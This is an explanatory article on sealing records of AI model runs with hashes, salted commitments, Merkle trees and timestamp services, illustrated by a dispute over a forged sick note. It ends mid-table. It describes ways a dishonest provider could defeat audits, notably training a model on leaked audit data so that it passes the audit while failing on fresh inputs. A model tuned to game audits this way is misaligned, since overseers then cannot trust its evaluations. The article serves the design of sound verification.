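# Hashes and timestamped commitments as records of how a machine learning model behaved

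## What hashes, commitments and timestamps can show about a model

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length. Someone who publishes that value on a known date can later produce the file and show that it existed by that date and has not changed since. The method works on any file, including one that describes a machine learning model's inputs and outputs.

Suppose that on 12 March a customer asked a company's language model to write a sick note in the name of a doctor who had never seen the patient. In October, the provider (the company that runs the model) says the model refused, but the customer says it wrote the note. Each has a log file that they could have written months after the exchange. A verifier, such as an auditor or a court, has to decide how much to trust the files.

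Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, argues that providers currently cannot prove to an outside auditor that a model refused a specific request, so investigators have to take the provider's word for it. The document is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and has no formal standing. It proposes keeping signed refusal records in a public log. According to Kamimura, such a record establishes that "a refusal was claimed and when", but most of the difficulty is in showing that the model actually refused.

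### Hash functions

The usual hash function is SHA-256, which returns a 256-bit digest for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same digest, and a small change to the file gives an unrelated digest. In hexadecimal, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the verifier holds a digest from March and the provider hands over a file in October, the verifier hashes the file and compares the two digests. A match means that this is the file from March, unless someone has found two files with the same digest.

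How hard a hash function is to attack depends on what the attacker starts with. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute, lists three properties a sound hash function should have. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) measures the strength of each property in bits, where N bits means an attacker needs about 2^N operations.

Preimage resistance means that an attacker who has only a digest cannot feasibly find a file that produces it. For SHA-256, the search takes about 2^256 trials. A published digest can still reveal what a record contains, because the definition assumes a randomly chosen digest and records of model runs are far from random. Someone who suspects that the record holds a stock refusal to a known prompt can hash that guess and check it in one trial. Providers can prevent this by hashing a secret random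 value, called a salt, together with the record.

Second-preimage resistance is the difficulty of finding a different file with the same digest as a given file. A provider would face this problem if it made an honest record and later wanted to replace it without changing the digest. For a short record, this again takes about 2^256 trials. For longer records, NIST reduces the 256-bit strength by the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A one-megabyte record has about 2^14 blocks, which leaves 242 bits of strength, and 2^242 operations are still infeasible.

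Collision resistance is the weakest of these, because the attacker may choose both files. After hashing n files, an attacker has about n²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^256, so a match becomes likely once n reaches roughly 2^128. A provider could cheat by preparing two records with the same digest in March, one with a refusal and one with a sick note, publishing the digest, and producing whichever record suited it in October. Since the provider writes the record it later has to stand by, the relevant security level in this dispute is 128 bits, which is still ample. A machine that hashed a billion billion files a second would need about ten trillion years to hash 2^128 of them.

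### Commitments and signatures

A commitment is a published value that fixes a record without revealing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a study of cryptographic audits of models, writes it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a fresh random value. The study requires the commitment to be hiding, so that com leaks nothing about m, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages.

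To commit to a record with a hash function, the provider draws a salt, hashes the salt and the record together, and publishes the digest. To open the commitment, the provider reveals the salt and the record, so anyone can recompute the digest. Binding depends on collision resistance. Hiding requires a little more than preimage resistance, because a function could be hard to invert and still leak part of the record. The usual argument for hiding treats SHA-256 digests as if they were random.

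No scheme can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, who could try every record with every random value. If only one record fits the published value, the opponent finds it and hiding fails. If several fit, an equally powerful provider could find a second one, and binding fails. Salted SHA-256 is safe only because both searches would take far too long for anyone to finish.

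Anyone can hash a file, so a digest doesn't show who made it, but a digital signature does. The signer hashes the file and then applies a second function with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to Dang, a properly implemented signature authenticates a file's origin, protects the file against alteration, and prevents the signer from disowning it later. The last of these matters most to the customer. If the sick note carries the provider's signature, the provider cannot dismiss it as a forgery unless it argues that someone stole the key.

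A signature gives no independent evidence of the date, because the provider holds its own key and can sign a file in October that is dated 12 March. The evidence has to come from an outside timestamp. For example, an independent service can sign the digest together with the current time. A commitment together with its timestamp is a seal.

### From Hooke's anagram to digital timestamps

Scientists made commitments long before they had computers. Robert Hooke found an instance of his law of springs in 1660 but announced the general law only in 1678, according to MacTutor's *Robert Hooke*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' archive on the history of mathematics. In between, he printed the letters ceiiinosssttuv, an anagram of "ut tensio, sic vis", or "as the extension, so the force". He did so in 1676 to establish priority, according to MacTutor's *Quotations Robert Hooke*. The anagram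 was a rather poor commitment, because a rival who already suspected the law could confirm the guess by checking its letters against the anagram, and Hooke could have claimed any other Latin sentence that the same letters spell.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) introduced a way to date digital files, which are easier to alter without leaving marks than the numbered, sewn-in pages of a laboratory notebook. In its basic scheme, a person sends only a document's digest to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never sees the document and does not need to store it. If the person later cannot produce a document that matches the digest, the timestamp is void. A verifier can likewise treat a provider's commitment as void if the provider declines to reveal what it committed to.

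Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp as evidence only against back-dating, because any amount of time may pass between writing a document and stamping it. Stornetta (1992) and his co-authors explain that to show a document existed before some moment, its author has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe, such as publishing a digest. To show that the document was created after some moment, the author has to include something in it that nobody could have predicted earlier. A timestamp of 12 March on the provider's record shows only that the record existed by that date. The record could describe a run from February, or a run that never took place.

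If someone breaks the hash function behind a timestamping system, all the earlier stamps come into question, whereas payments already made would stand if the function behind a payment system were broken. SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit digest, should have offered 80 bits of collision resistance, but in 2006 NIST accepted that an attack needing about 2^63 operations was practical. NIST named timestamping among the uses most affected, because one party prepares the message that another party signs. A collision attack does not by itself let anyone replace an honest record, which would take a second preimage, but the verifier would have to ask whether the provider already had the attack when it made the seal. Haber and Stornetta note that a strict file format makes forgery harder, because the forger needs two files with the same hash that both make sense.

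### One output and a model's behaviour

So far the record could have been any file. To see what a record of a model run leaves out, it helps to write the model's behaviour as a mapping:

output = f(weights, input, settings, random numbers, software)

The weights are the numbers that training produced, often many billions of them. The input is everything the model reads before it answers, including the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the earlier turns of the conversation. The settings include the temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely next word. The random numbers determine which word it picks. The software matters because computers round numbers, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, which occasionally changes which word the model picks.

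A record of one run shows the output for one input, one choice of settings and one set of random numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^100 possible inputs of twenty pieces, even if the settings and random numbers stay the same, so no collection of records will cover more than a tiny fraction of possible runs.

Even the request of 12 March may correspond to several points. If the model refuses that request nine times in ten, with independent random numbers each time, and the customer sent it ten times, the chance that the model complied at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The provider could then hold an honest record of a refusal while the customer holds an honest record of the sick note. "The model refused the request" can describe one run or a tendency, and people who argue over model behaviour often switch between the two meanings.

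### Four claims

People who cite a seal as evidence about a model may have any of four claims in mind:

- (a) This record existed by time t, and nobody has altered it since.
- (b) The named model produced the output in the record.
- (c) The model still behaves this way.
- (d) The model behaves likewise on inputs that nobody recorded.

A seal alone establishes only (a). The dispute over the sick note depends on (a) and (b). A regulator who wants to know whether the provider's model refuses to forge medical documents is asking about (c) and (d), which even many seals from March will not establish.

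Claim (a) is close to Haber and Stornetta's description in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that the document existed in exactly its current form at the stated time. This can be true even if the document's contents are false. If the provider sealed a refusal on 12 March and the customer sealed a sick note the same day, both seals would pass every check even if one party had invented its text.

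*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) studies the programs that a language model builds from written theories. The experimenters had a commercial authority timestamp every sealed file and also anchored the digests to Bitcoin's public ledger. They concede that even these measures cannot rule out that a dishonest experimenter made undisclosed requests to the model, partly because the provider does not publicly sign the model's responses.

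Claim (b) needs evidence about the computation itself. A model name in the record is only a statement by whoever wrote it, and in Kamimura's draft the model identifier is an optional line of text. Better evidence can come from attestation, a statement signed by protected hardware about which software ran and on what data. In the scheme from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware signs a digest of the weights, fixes digests of the private inputs before the computation starts, and then signs another statement that ties the model, inputs and system prompt to the output. The verifier has to trust the hardware instead of the provider.

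The other main kind of evidence is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the version that Luck and colleagues describe, the provider first publishes a commitment to a private model. It later sends the client an output with a proof that the committed model computed it from the client's input. Proofs that need less computation may give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines security against a provider that runs a different model from the committed one, but its definition includes an error term ε and is relative to stated distributions of models and queries. A verifier who has the weights can try running the model again and may need neither kind of evidence.

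Claim (c) needs evidence from the present, because even a perfect proof about the model in March doesn't rule out that the provider swapped it in April. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose model for deciding claims has passed an audit, and whose customers want to know that the insurer still uses it. The verifier can give the model the recorded input again today, or ask for proofs of type (b) for today's outputs and check them against the old commitment to the weights. The evidence also has to cover the other terms of the mapping, because a new system prompt or a different temperature can make a model with the same weights write a sick note it previously refused to write.

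Claim (d) needs a statistical argument from a sample, and the strength of that argument depends heavily on who knew the sample beforehand. Luck and colleagues built an attack in which the provider sees the audit data first and designs its training data to fit. The model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The commitments and proofs in such an audit can all be valid, because they cover only the model's behaviour on the inputs the auditor used. To support a claim about other inputs, the auditor needs test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

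## Turning inputs and outputs into a sealed record

Suppose that, after the argument over the sick note, the provider adds a second model to screen requests for medical documents before they reach the first. For each request, the screening model outputs one word, ALLOW or REFUSE. The provider wants to be able to show later how the screening model behaved in March, so it runs the model once on each of 1,000 requests that customers sent through a web form and seals the records. The form offers a few dozen standard wordings and adds the customer's nine-digit number.

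For each run, the provider must record what happened, encode the record as an exact string of bytes, and hash the bytes with a salt. It then combines the 1,000 commitments into one digest and has an outside service timestamp it. Mistakes in the early steps are easy to miss. If the provider's software formats a record slightly differently in October than it did in March, the digests won't match, and nobody can tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was fraud or a stray space.

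### The fields of a record

Record 417 might contain the following, with the longer values shortened.

| Field | Value in record 417 | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | med-screen 2.1 | Whether the provider tested the model its customers use or an internal one |
| Digest of the weights | SHA-256, 7be1… | Whether the provider later changed the weights and kept the name |
| System prompt | The full text | Whether an unmentioned instruction produced the verdict |
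| Full input | The request, the customer number and any earlier turns | Whether the provider left out something the model read |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 0.7, seed 9007199254740993 | Whether the provider used unusual settings or picked a convenient seed afterwards |
| Software and hardware versions | The program that ran the model, the number format, the graphics card | Whether a different machine could explain a different answer on replay |
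| Output | REFUSE | What the model answered, to the letter |
| Run number | 417 of 1,000 | Whether the provider dropped or repeated runs |

The full input should be the text the model received, which often differs from what the customer typed. Before a chat model runs, other software joins the system prompt and the turns of the conversation into one string, with markers between them. Some programs also add the current date. If the provider records only the separate pieces, a later version of the software may join them differently, and a replay will then test a different input.

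The record needs to include every setting, even those the provider left at their defaults, because a newer version of the software may have different defaults. A verifier also needs the seed, the number from which the program derives its random numbers, to replay the run. Even with the same seed, another machine can produce a different word.

The run number addresses selective reporting. If the provider ran request 417 three times, got ALLOW twice and kept only the refusal, every other field in the record could still be accurate. If runs are numbered from 1 to 1,000 and the total is fixed in advance, a reader can detect a missing or repeated number, but not runs that the provider made outside the numbering.

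The provider fills in all of these fields, so the verifier still needs attestation, a proof or a replay to test whether the named weights produced the output. But the fields do make the provider's claim specific. A provider that recorded only "our model refused" could later choose whichever weights, prompt and temperature made that true.

### Fixing the bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and the same record can have many byte forms. JSON, the usual text format for structured data, allows fields in any order, spaces between them, and several spellings of the same number. Two programs might write three of the fields in record 417 as

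```
{ "temperature": 0.70, "seed": "9007199254740993", "run": 417 }
{"run":417,"temperature":7e-1,"seed":"9007199254740993"}
```

Any program that reads these lines gets the same data, but their digests have nothing in common. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form, meaning that each set of data has exactly one spelling. Their scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level, leaves lists in their original order, and writes each number in the way JavaScript would. It then encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual byte encoding for text. Both lines become

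```
{"run":417,"seed":"9007199254740993","temperature":0.7}
```

The seed is in quotation marks because Rundgren and colleagues treat every JSON number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which cannot represent all whole numbers above 2^53. Without the quotation marks, the seeds 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both become 9007199254740992, and a replay from the record could start from the wrong seed. The scheme therefore requires such numbers to be written as strings. Strings can also change if a program interprets them while parsing. In one of the RFC's examples, a parser turns the time "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into a date object and writes it back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z", which changes the digest.

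The scheme's canonical form also preserves the difference between two ways of writing é that look the same. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows either a single character (the bytes c3 a9) or a plain e followed by a combining accent (65 cc 81). If a customer called Chloé typed her name on a phone that used one version and the provider's database later converted it to the other, her record would no longer match its digest.

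Unicode normalisation converts all text to one of the two forms. The provider should normalise the request before the model reads it and use that same string for the run and the record. The model may split the two forms of é into different word pieces, so normalising only the stored copy would record an input the model never read. The provider should leave the output exactly as the model produced it. If the program cuts an answer off in the middle of a character, the remaining bytes may not be valid text, and a canonicaliser that follows the RFC has to stop with an error. Storing the output's raw bytes in an encoding such as base64, which represents any bytes as plain text, avoids this.

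A provider could skip much of this by keeping the original file and handing over the same bytes in October. That is the simplest method when one program writes the file and nobody changes it afterward. Canonical JSON is more useful when records pass through databases that take them apart and rebuild them.

Joining several values before hashing them creates another ambiguity. "ab" joined with "c" gives "abc", and so does "a" joined with "bc", so both pairs have the same digest even if the hash function is secure. In the example, run number 41 followed by a request that begins "7 days off work" gives the same bytes as run number 417 followed by " days off work". The usual remedy is to put each value's length in front of it, so that the first pair becomes "2:ab1:c" and the second becomes "1:a2:bc". Inside a JSON record, the quotation marks and commas keep the fields apart, so the lengths matter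 mainly when the provider joins a record to something else. From here on, H(x, y, z) means the SHA-256 digest of x, y and z joined with their lengths in front.

### A digest of the weights and a digest of behaviour

The digest of the weights in record 417 should be computed with a published method that the verifier can repeat. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on Sigstore, a project that lets software publishers sign files without managing long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an account from a company such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a temporary key to that account. The publisher signs with the key, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public append-only log.

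A large model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format, in which the publisher lists every file with its digest and signs the whole list, called a manifest. To check a copy, the verifier validates the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends a manifest over separate signatures for each file. Separate signatures would leave the verifier with several things to collect and check.

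Meiklejohn and colleagues' library splits a large file into chunks C1 to Cn, one gigabyte each by default, and computes

H(H(C1) ‖ … ‖ H(Cn))

where ‖ means joining. The chunks do not depend on one another, so many processors can work at once. On a 128-processor machine, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took about one second to hash. Llama-3.1-405B, whose files came to almost 2,300 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, mainly because the machine could not hold the files in memory and had to read them from disk. A provider can easily afford this once per model version, but it won't want to repeat it for every run. The chunk size affects the result, so the record has to name the method along with the digest.

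A digest of this kind covers more than the weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a small, signed IBM model failed verification after only its configuration file was deleted. The digest also depends on how the weights are saved. According to the documentation for Sigstore's signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the library can hash files and parts of files but cannot yet hash the individual arrays of numbers inside them. Saving the same weights as ten files instead of five, or in another file format, changes the digest even though the model would answer every request as before.

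Hashing the arrays themselves would avoid the packaging problem. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes a model layer by layer as it loads into a graphics card's memory, up to 269 times faster than its baseline on an ordinary processor. This also checks the copy that the card is about to run, which a hash of the stored files does not. However, the design assumes that the party running the check is honest and the attacker is upstream, whereas in this dispute the provider under suspicion runs the check.

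A verifier can't learn how a model answers from a digest of its weights, even a perfect one. Meiklejohn and colleagues similarly point out that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does. CoSAI would let a publisher add signed claims about the model's properties, such as a test score, but signing a claim doesn't make it true.

The provider could instead hash the 1,000 outputs in order, which gives a digest of behaviour. Repacking the files doesn't change this digest, but changing any verdict does. The digest doesn't identify the weights, because different models can return the same 1,000 outputs. For example, if a retrained model disagrees with the original on one request in a thousand, and the 1,000 requests are an independent random sample, the two models match on all of them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The same weights may also give a different digest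 if the system prompt changes.

The provider should seal the digest of the weights in the same record as the output, so that the commitment fixes the claim that these weights gave this verdict. If the provider later repacks the model, it can keep the old files or publish a signed statement that the old and new digests refer to the same weights. A verifier with access to both sets of files can check that statement by loading them and comparing the weights. Compressing the weights to a lower precision produces a new model for this purpose, and CoSAI asks for a new signature after such a change.

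### Salts and the guessing attack

The provider can now commit to a record. It computes

c = H(tag, salt, record)

The tag is a fixed label such as "screening record, version 1", so that a digest made for one purpose cannot pass for another. The salt is 32 random bytes, and the record is the canonical JSON.

Without the salt, the published value c would not hide much. Suppose a journalist wants to know whose request record 417 contains and whether the model refused it. She knows the form's wording, and the other fields are the same in most of the 1,000 records, so she can learn them from the first record the provider opens. She then has to guess only a nine-digit customer number, which has 10^9 possible values, and a verdict, which has two. She builds all 2 × 10^9 candidate records, hashes each one and compares the result with c. At 10^10 hashes a second, this takes 0.2 seconds.

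That speed is realistic for one computer. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second in a password-guessing program, and that Nvidia's H200, a far more expensive data-centre card, computed 15.1 billion. At the higher rate, the journalist needs 0.07 seconds. But SHA-256 processes a short password in one block and a 2,000-byte record in 32, so a fairer estimate for one gaming card is about two seconds. If she already knows the customer's number, she only has to compute two hashes.

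A record might contain something unpredictable, such as a random seed, which would slow her down. The provider shouldn't rely on this, because many programs use a constant or the run number as the seed. With a 256-bit salt, she has to guess the salt along with the record. Even if she has only one candidate record left, there are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible salts, and the gaming card would need around 10^59 years to try them all.

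Websites also salt passwords before hashing them, which stops attackers from using a table computed in advance, but they usually store the salt next to the digest. A commitment's salt has to stay secret until the provider opens the record. It also has to be different for every record. If all 1,000 records shared one salt, opening the first would reveal it, and the journalist could attack the other 999 as if they had none. The salts must also come from a cryptographic random number generator. A generator that starts from a 32-bit seed can produce only about four billion different salts, and with a known customer number and two possible verdicts, the gaming card could test them all in seconds.

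If the provider loses a salt, it cannot open the commitment, even if it still has the record. It would have to search for the salt by trial and error, just as the journalist would. The verifier can't tell whether the provider lost the salt or deleted it because the record was embarrassing, and can treat the commitment as void in both cases. The salts for the whole example take up only 32 kilobytes, so keeping several copies is easy. The provider can instead derive every salt from one secret key and the run number, using a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. It then has to back up only the key, but anyone who steals the key can make the guessing attack on every record.

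### Committing to the input and the output separately

With a single commitment per record, the provider has to reveal all of record 417 or none of it. It may want to show that the model refused without revealing who asked. It can do so by committing to the parts and then hashing the commitments together:

- a = H("input", salt 1, input)
- b = H("output", salt 2, output)
- d = H("context", salt 3, remaining fields)
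- c = H("record", a, b, d)

The input here includes the system prompt, because the model received it and the rest of the input as one string. To open only the output, the provider reveals the word REFUSE and salt 2, and gives only the digests a and d for the other parts. The verifier computes b from the revealed output and salt, then c from a, b and d. Sending the two digests adds 64 bytes. The provider can't pair the output of record 417 with the input of record 502, because c commits to all three parts together.

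Each part needs its own salt. If the input and output shared one, opening the input would reveal the salt, and anyone could then find the verdict by trying both possible values. The separate labels stop the provider from presenting a commitment to an input as a commitment to an output. A provider could split the record further, for example to keep the customer number apart from the request. Withholding any part limits what the verifier can check, and without the input the verifier can't replay the run.

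### A Merkle tree for 1,000 records

The provider now has 1,000 commitments of 32 bytes each. It could publish the full list, which would work well at 32 kilobytes. For a million records, the list would be 32 megabytes, and anyone checking a single record would need the whole list or have to trust someone's extract. A Merkle tree reduces the list to one digest and still lets the provider open records one at a time.

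The provider places the 1,000 commitments in a row as the leaves of the tree, then adds 24 fixed blank leaves at the end, because a tree with ten levels of pairing has 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. It hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs and repeats this on each new row until one digest, the root, remains. Changing one byte of a record changes its commitment and every digest above it, including the root.

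To show that record 417 is in the tree, the provider gives the verifier an inclusion path, which contains the neighbouring digest at each level. The first digest is the commitment to record 418. The verifier hashes it together with the commitment to 417, then hashes the result with the digest that covers records 419 and 420, then with the one for 421 to 424, and so on. The last digest in the path covers the second half of the tree, leaves 513 to 1,024. If the final result equals the published root, record 417 was among the leaves. The path has ten digests, or 320 bytes. A tree for a million records has twenty levels, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so each path is 640 bytes. None of these digests reveals anything about the other records, because all the leaves are salted.

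In Gan and Ghodsi's general description, the builder adds a padding node to any row with an odd number of digests. Some programs instead copy the last digest, which can give two different lists the same root. Without blank leaves, the 1,000 commitments shrink to rows of 500, 250 and 125. The last of those 125 digests covers eight records, so copying it gives the same root as a list of 1,008 records in which the last eight appear twice. Blank leaves avoid the problem as long as nobody can mistake them for records.

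The provider also has to hash leaves and inner nodes differently. Suppose it used no tags and computed each commitment by hashing a 32-byte salt followed by the record. An inner node is the hash of two 32-byte digests, so someone could present the left digest as a salt and the right one as a 32-byte record. The hash would match, although the provider never made such a record. A verifier who expects readable JSON would notice that the record is gibberish, but one who expects an encrypted record might not. Using H("record", …) for leaves and H("node", left, right) for inner nodes prevents this confusion unless someone finds a collision.

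Even with tags, the provider could put an inner node where leaf 417 belongs and place two records below it, one with ALLOW and one with REFUSE. In October it could open whichever suited it with a valid path of eleven digests. The verifier can prevent this by requiring exactly ten digests and checking that the left and right turns lead to the position that matches the run number. The verifier needs to know the tree's size to do this, so the provider should publish a short signed statement with the record format, the number of records and the root. It sends the digest of this statement to the timestamping service.

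An inclusion path can show that a record is in the tree, but not that one is absent. If the customer says the provider left out her request, the provider would have to open every input or use another structure. For a similar problem with training data, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge set, which lets its owner prove whether an item is in a hidden collection without revealing the rest.

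### Constant-size evidence structures

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes a somewhat different design for settings such as clinical trials, where inspectors may ask about one event years later. Ordinary log entries vary in length, and the length can reveal information, since a long entry may mean a long clinical note. In Kao's design, the record of every event has the same number of bytes.

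The system designer chooses k fields, usually 8 to 12, such as the inputs, the outputs, the model version and the environment. For each field i, a fixed procedure φi extracts the relevant part of the event E and writes it as bytes. The evidence consists of the k digests H(φ1(E)), …, H(φk(E)) and a signature over all of them. The provider then links the evidence items through a Merkle tree or a hash chain, in which each link is the hash of the previous link and the next item.

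With 256-bit digests and a typical 64-byte signature, record 417 would take up between 320 and 448 bytes, however long the request was. At that size, a million items should take up less than half a gigabyte, although Kao estimates "a few gigabytes" with signatures and minimal metadata. Either amount is manageable. Kao's prototype took about 28 microseconds per event on one processor core, so the 1,000 records would take about 0.03 seconds, and speed is unlikely to matter in choosing between the two designs.

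Privacy may well be the deciding factor in whether to hash each field separately, because Kao's construction doesn't specify a salt. Without one, separate hashes make guessing easier than a single hash of the whole record would. To attack an unsalted digest of record 417, the journalist had to know all the other fields and try every combination of customer number and verdict. With separate hashes, she can guess each field without knowing the others. If the verdict has its own field, two hashes reveal it, and a field for the customer number takes at most 10^9 more, or about 0.04 seconds on the gaming card. She can also count the refusals without guessing anything, because the verdict field would have only two different digests across all 1,000 items. Kao leaves the procedures φi to the designer and warns that poor choices could undermine privacy. A designer could prevent both the guessing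 and the counting by adding a fresh salt to every field, which would make the fields much like the separate commitments above.

Kao proves several security properties, but their names suggest more protection than someone disputing the provider's account would get. For evidence binding, Kao proves that finding two events that fit the same evidence is at most k times as easy as finding a collision, provided that any two different events differ in at least one encoded field. That condition is also the reason for fixing the bytes and prefixing the lengths. For tamper detection, Kao proves that an outsider without the signing key cannot produce valid evidence for a new event. Kao infers that valid evidence can come only from "honest executions", but the signing procedure in the proof accepts any event it receives, so a provider that holds the key can sign a refusal that never took place.

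Under the third theorem, on "non-equivocation", nobody can feasibly find two different sequences of events whose chains end in the same digest. The theorem does not cover a provider that shows the auditor and the customer different chains with different final digests. The proof also has a small gap. If a link in a chain equalled the all-zero value from which every chain starts, the part after that link would, on its own, end in the same digest as the whole chain, without a hash collision. Nobody knows how to make SHA-256 return all zeros, so the gap has no practical effect, and a signed count of the records closes it.

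The choice between a chain and a tree matters more for the 1,000 requests. To prove that record 417 belongs to a chain with a given final link, the provider has to supply the link before the record and all 583 later items, which is at least 149 kilobytes of digests. The same proof from a tree takes 320 bytes. A chain suits a provider that wants to fix the order of events as each one arrives, whereas a provider that already has all 1,000 records can build the tree at once.

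Kao also reports from commercial deployments that older systems often lack clear boundaries between events, so another program has to assemble the records from existing logs. That program needs as much scrutiny as the hashing. If it takes the system prompt from the current configuration file instead of from the run itself, record 417 will contain the wrong prompt even though its commitment and path are valid.

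## Proving when the record was made

Suppose the provider finished the runs on 20 March and wrote that date in its signed statement, which contains the root of a tree over 1,000 records. The date doesn't prove when the record was made, because the provider could have created all the files in October on a computer with its clock set back to March. An outsider has to supply the date. Outsiders can also supply a wrong date, as Comandini (2018) notes in a thesis on timestamping, so the methods differ mainly in who would have to lie to produce a false one.

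### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority is a service that signs digests together with the current time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual protocol, better known as RFC 3161. For the provider's statement, it works as follows:

1. The provider hashes the statement and sends the authority the digest, the name of the hash function and a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
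2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the digest has the right length. It doesn't examine the digest any further.
3. The authority puts the digest, the nonce, the time in UTC, a serial number and an identifier for its security policy into a token. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The provider checks the signature, confirms that the digest and nonce are the ones it sent, makes sure that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate, and stores the token with the statement.

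The nonce is optional, but without it someone on the network could answer the provider's request with an old token for the same digest. A provider with a reliable clock can also catch this by checking the time in the token.

A token may include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 09:45:10 and the accuracy is one second, the authority made the token between 09:45:09 and 09:45:11. If the customer gets a token for her own file from another authority with the same accuracy, the two tokens show which token was made first only if their times are more than two seconds apart. An authority can promise that the times in its own tokens always give the right order.

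The token does not name whoever requested it, but the provider signed the statement before hashing it, so the signature fills this gap.

The weak point is the authority's key, because anyone who steals it can sign tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, even one from before the theft. The authority's log of past tokens, or a second token from a different authority, may help to separate genuine tokens from forgeries. When an authority retires a key and revokes its certificate, earlier tokens stay valid if it gives a reason such as closing the service. If it gives no reason, all tokens signed with that key become invalid.

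A dishonest timestamping authority can back-date a token without anyone stealing its signing key. Adams and colleagues allow an organisation to run an authority for internal use. If the provider did that, the verifier would again be relying on the provider's clock.

### Linked timestamping

Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper included a defence against a dishonest service. The service links its stamps in a hash chain. For stamp number n, it computes

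L(n) = H(L(n−1), n, time, digest)

and signs the result. If the provider's stamp is number 5,001, then number 5,002, which might belong to a hospital, contains a hash that depends on it. To slip a forged stamp into March, the service would have to recompute every later link, and the results would contradict the ones that its other customers already hold.

This works only if those customers have kept their stamps and are not helping with the fraud. The service can make the chain harder to rewrite by regularly publishing the latest link somewhere with many copies, such as a newspaper. The service could still rebuild the links added since the last publication if its customers cooperated. If it publishes once a week, a verifier who does not trust the service at all can date a stamp only to within about a week. The verifier also needs the links between the stamp and the published value, so somebody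 has to keep them if the service closes.

### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

Bitcoin's public ledger is also a chain of links, but no single service runs it. Each link is a block containing a batch of payments and the hash of the previous block. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, which takes an enormous number of hash computations. To alter a block from March, an attacker would have to redo that work for that block and every later one, and overtake the miners that are still adding new blocks.

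*OpenTimestamps* describes a free system that Todd built to date files with the Bitcoin ledger. The provider's program adds a random value to the statement's digest, hashes the result and sends the new hash to a public server. Once a second, the server combines the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server. The calendar server saves the root and later includes it with many others in one Bitcoin transaction, so a single transaction can date 10,000 files.

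After about a second, the provider has an incomplete timestamp, which is a path from its digest to a value held by the calendar. A few hours later, the calendar can supply the rest of the path, which runs through the payment and the block's own Merkle tree to the 80-byte block header, which contains a time. The verifier repeats the hashes along the path and compares the result with the header in their own copy of the ledger. In one of Todd's examples, the path from a file containing "Hello World!" ends at block 358,391, from 28 May 2015.

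The miner who makes a block sets its timestamp, and Bitcoin's rules require only that it be approximately right. Todd estimates that the timestamp is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizable minority of miners try to falsify it, and almost certainly to within a day.

The calendar's operator can't forge a date, but the calendar could shut down before the provider has fetched the rest of the path. The program uses two calendars by default, and either one is enough. The provider should still complete the timestamp within a day or so and store it with the statement. After that, the verifier needs only the ledger to check the timestamp.

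### Logs and messages

A transparency log is a public append-only list, such as the one where Sigstore records model signatures. The provider submits its digest, and the operator returns a signed receipt with a time and proof of the entry's position. The operator's clock sets the time, but the operator can't secretly insert an entry among older ones as long as outsiders save and compare copies of the log's root. Todd mentions website certificate logs as a possible source of dates for a future version of OpenTimestamps.

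The simplest method is to e-mail the digest to someone the verifier trusts, such as an auditor. The date at the top of an e-mail comes from the sender's computer, so the verifier should use the time the recipient's mail server added. A single recipient might lose the message or side with the provider, so it is safer to send the digest to several recipients with different interests.

| Method | Precision | Delay | Cost | Whom to trust | How it fails |
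|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | Often a second | Seconds | Free or a fee | The authority | A stolen key or a dishonest authority allows back-dating |
| Linked timestamping | The service's clock, or the publication interval if the service is dishonest | Seconds, then until the next publication | Usually a fee | The service, until it publishes the next link | The service rewrites unpublished links or loses old ones |
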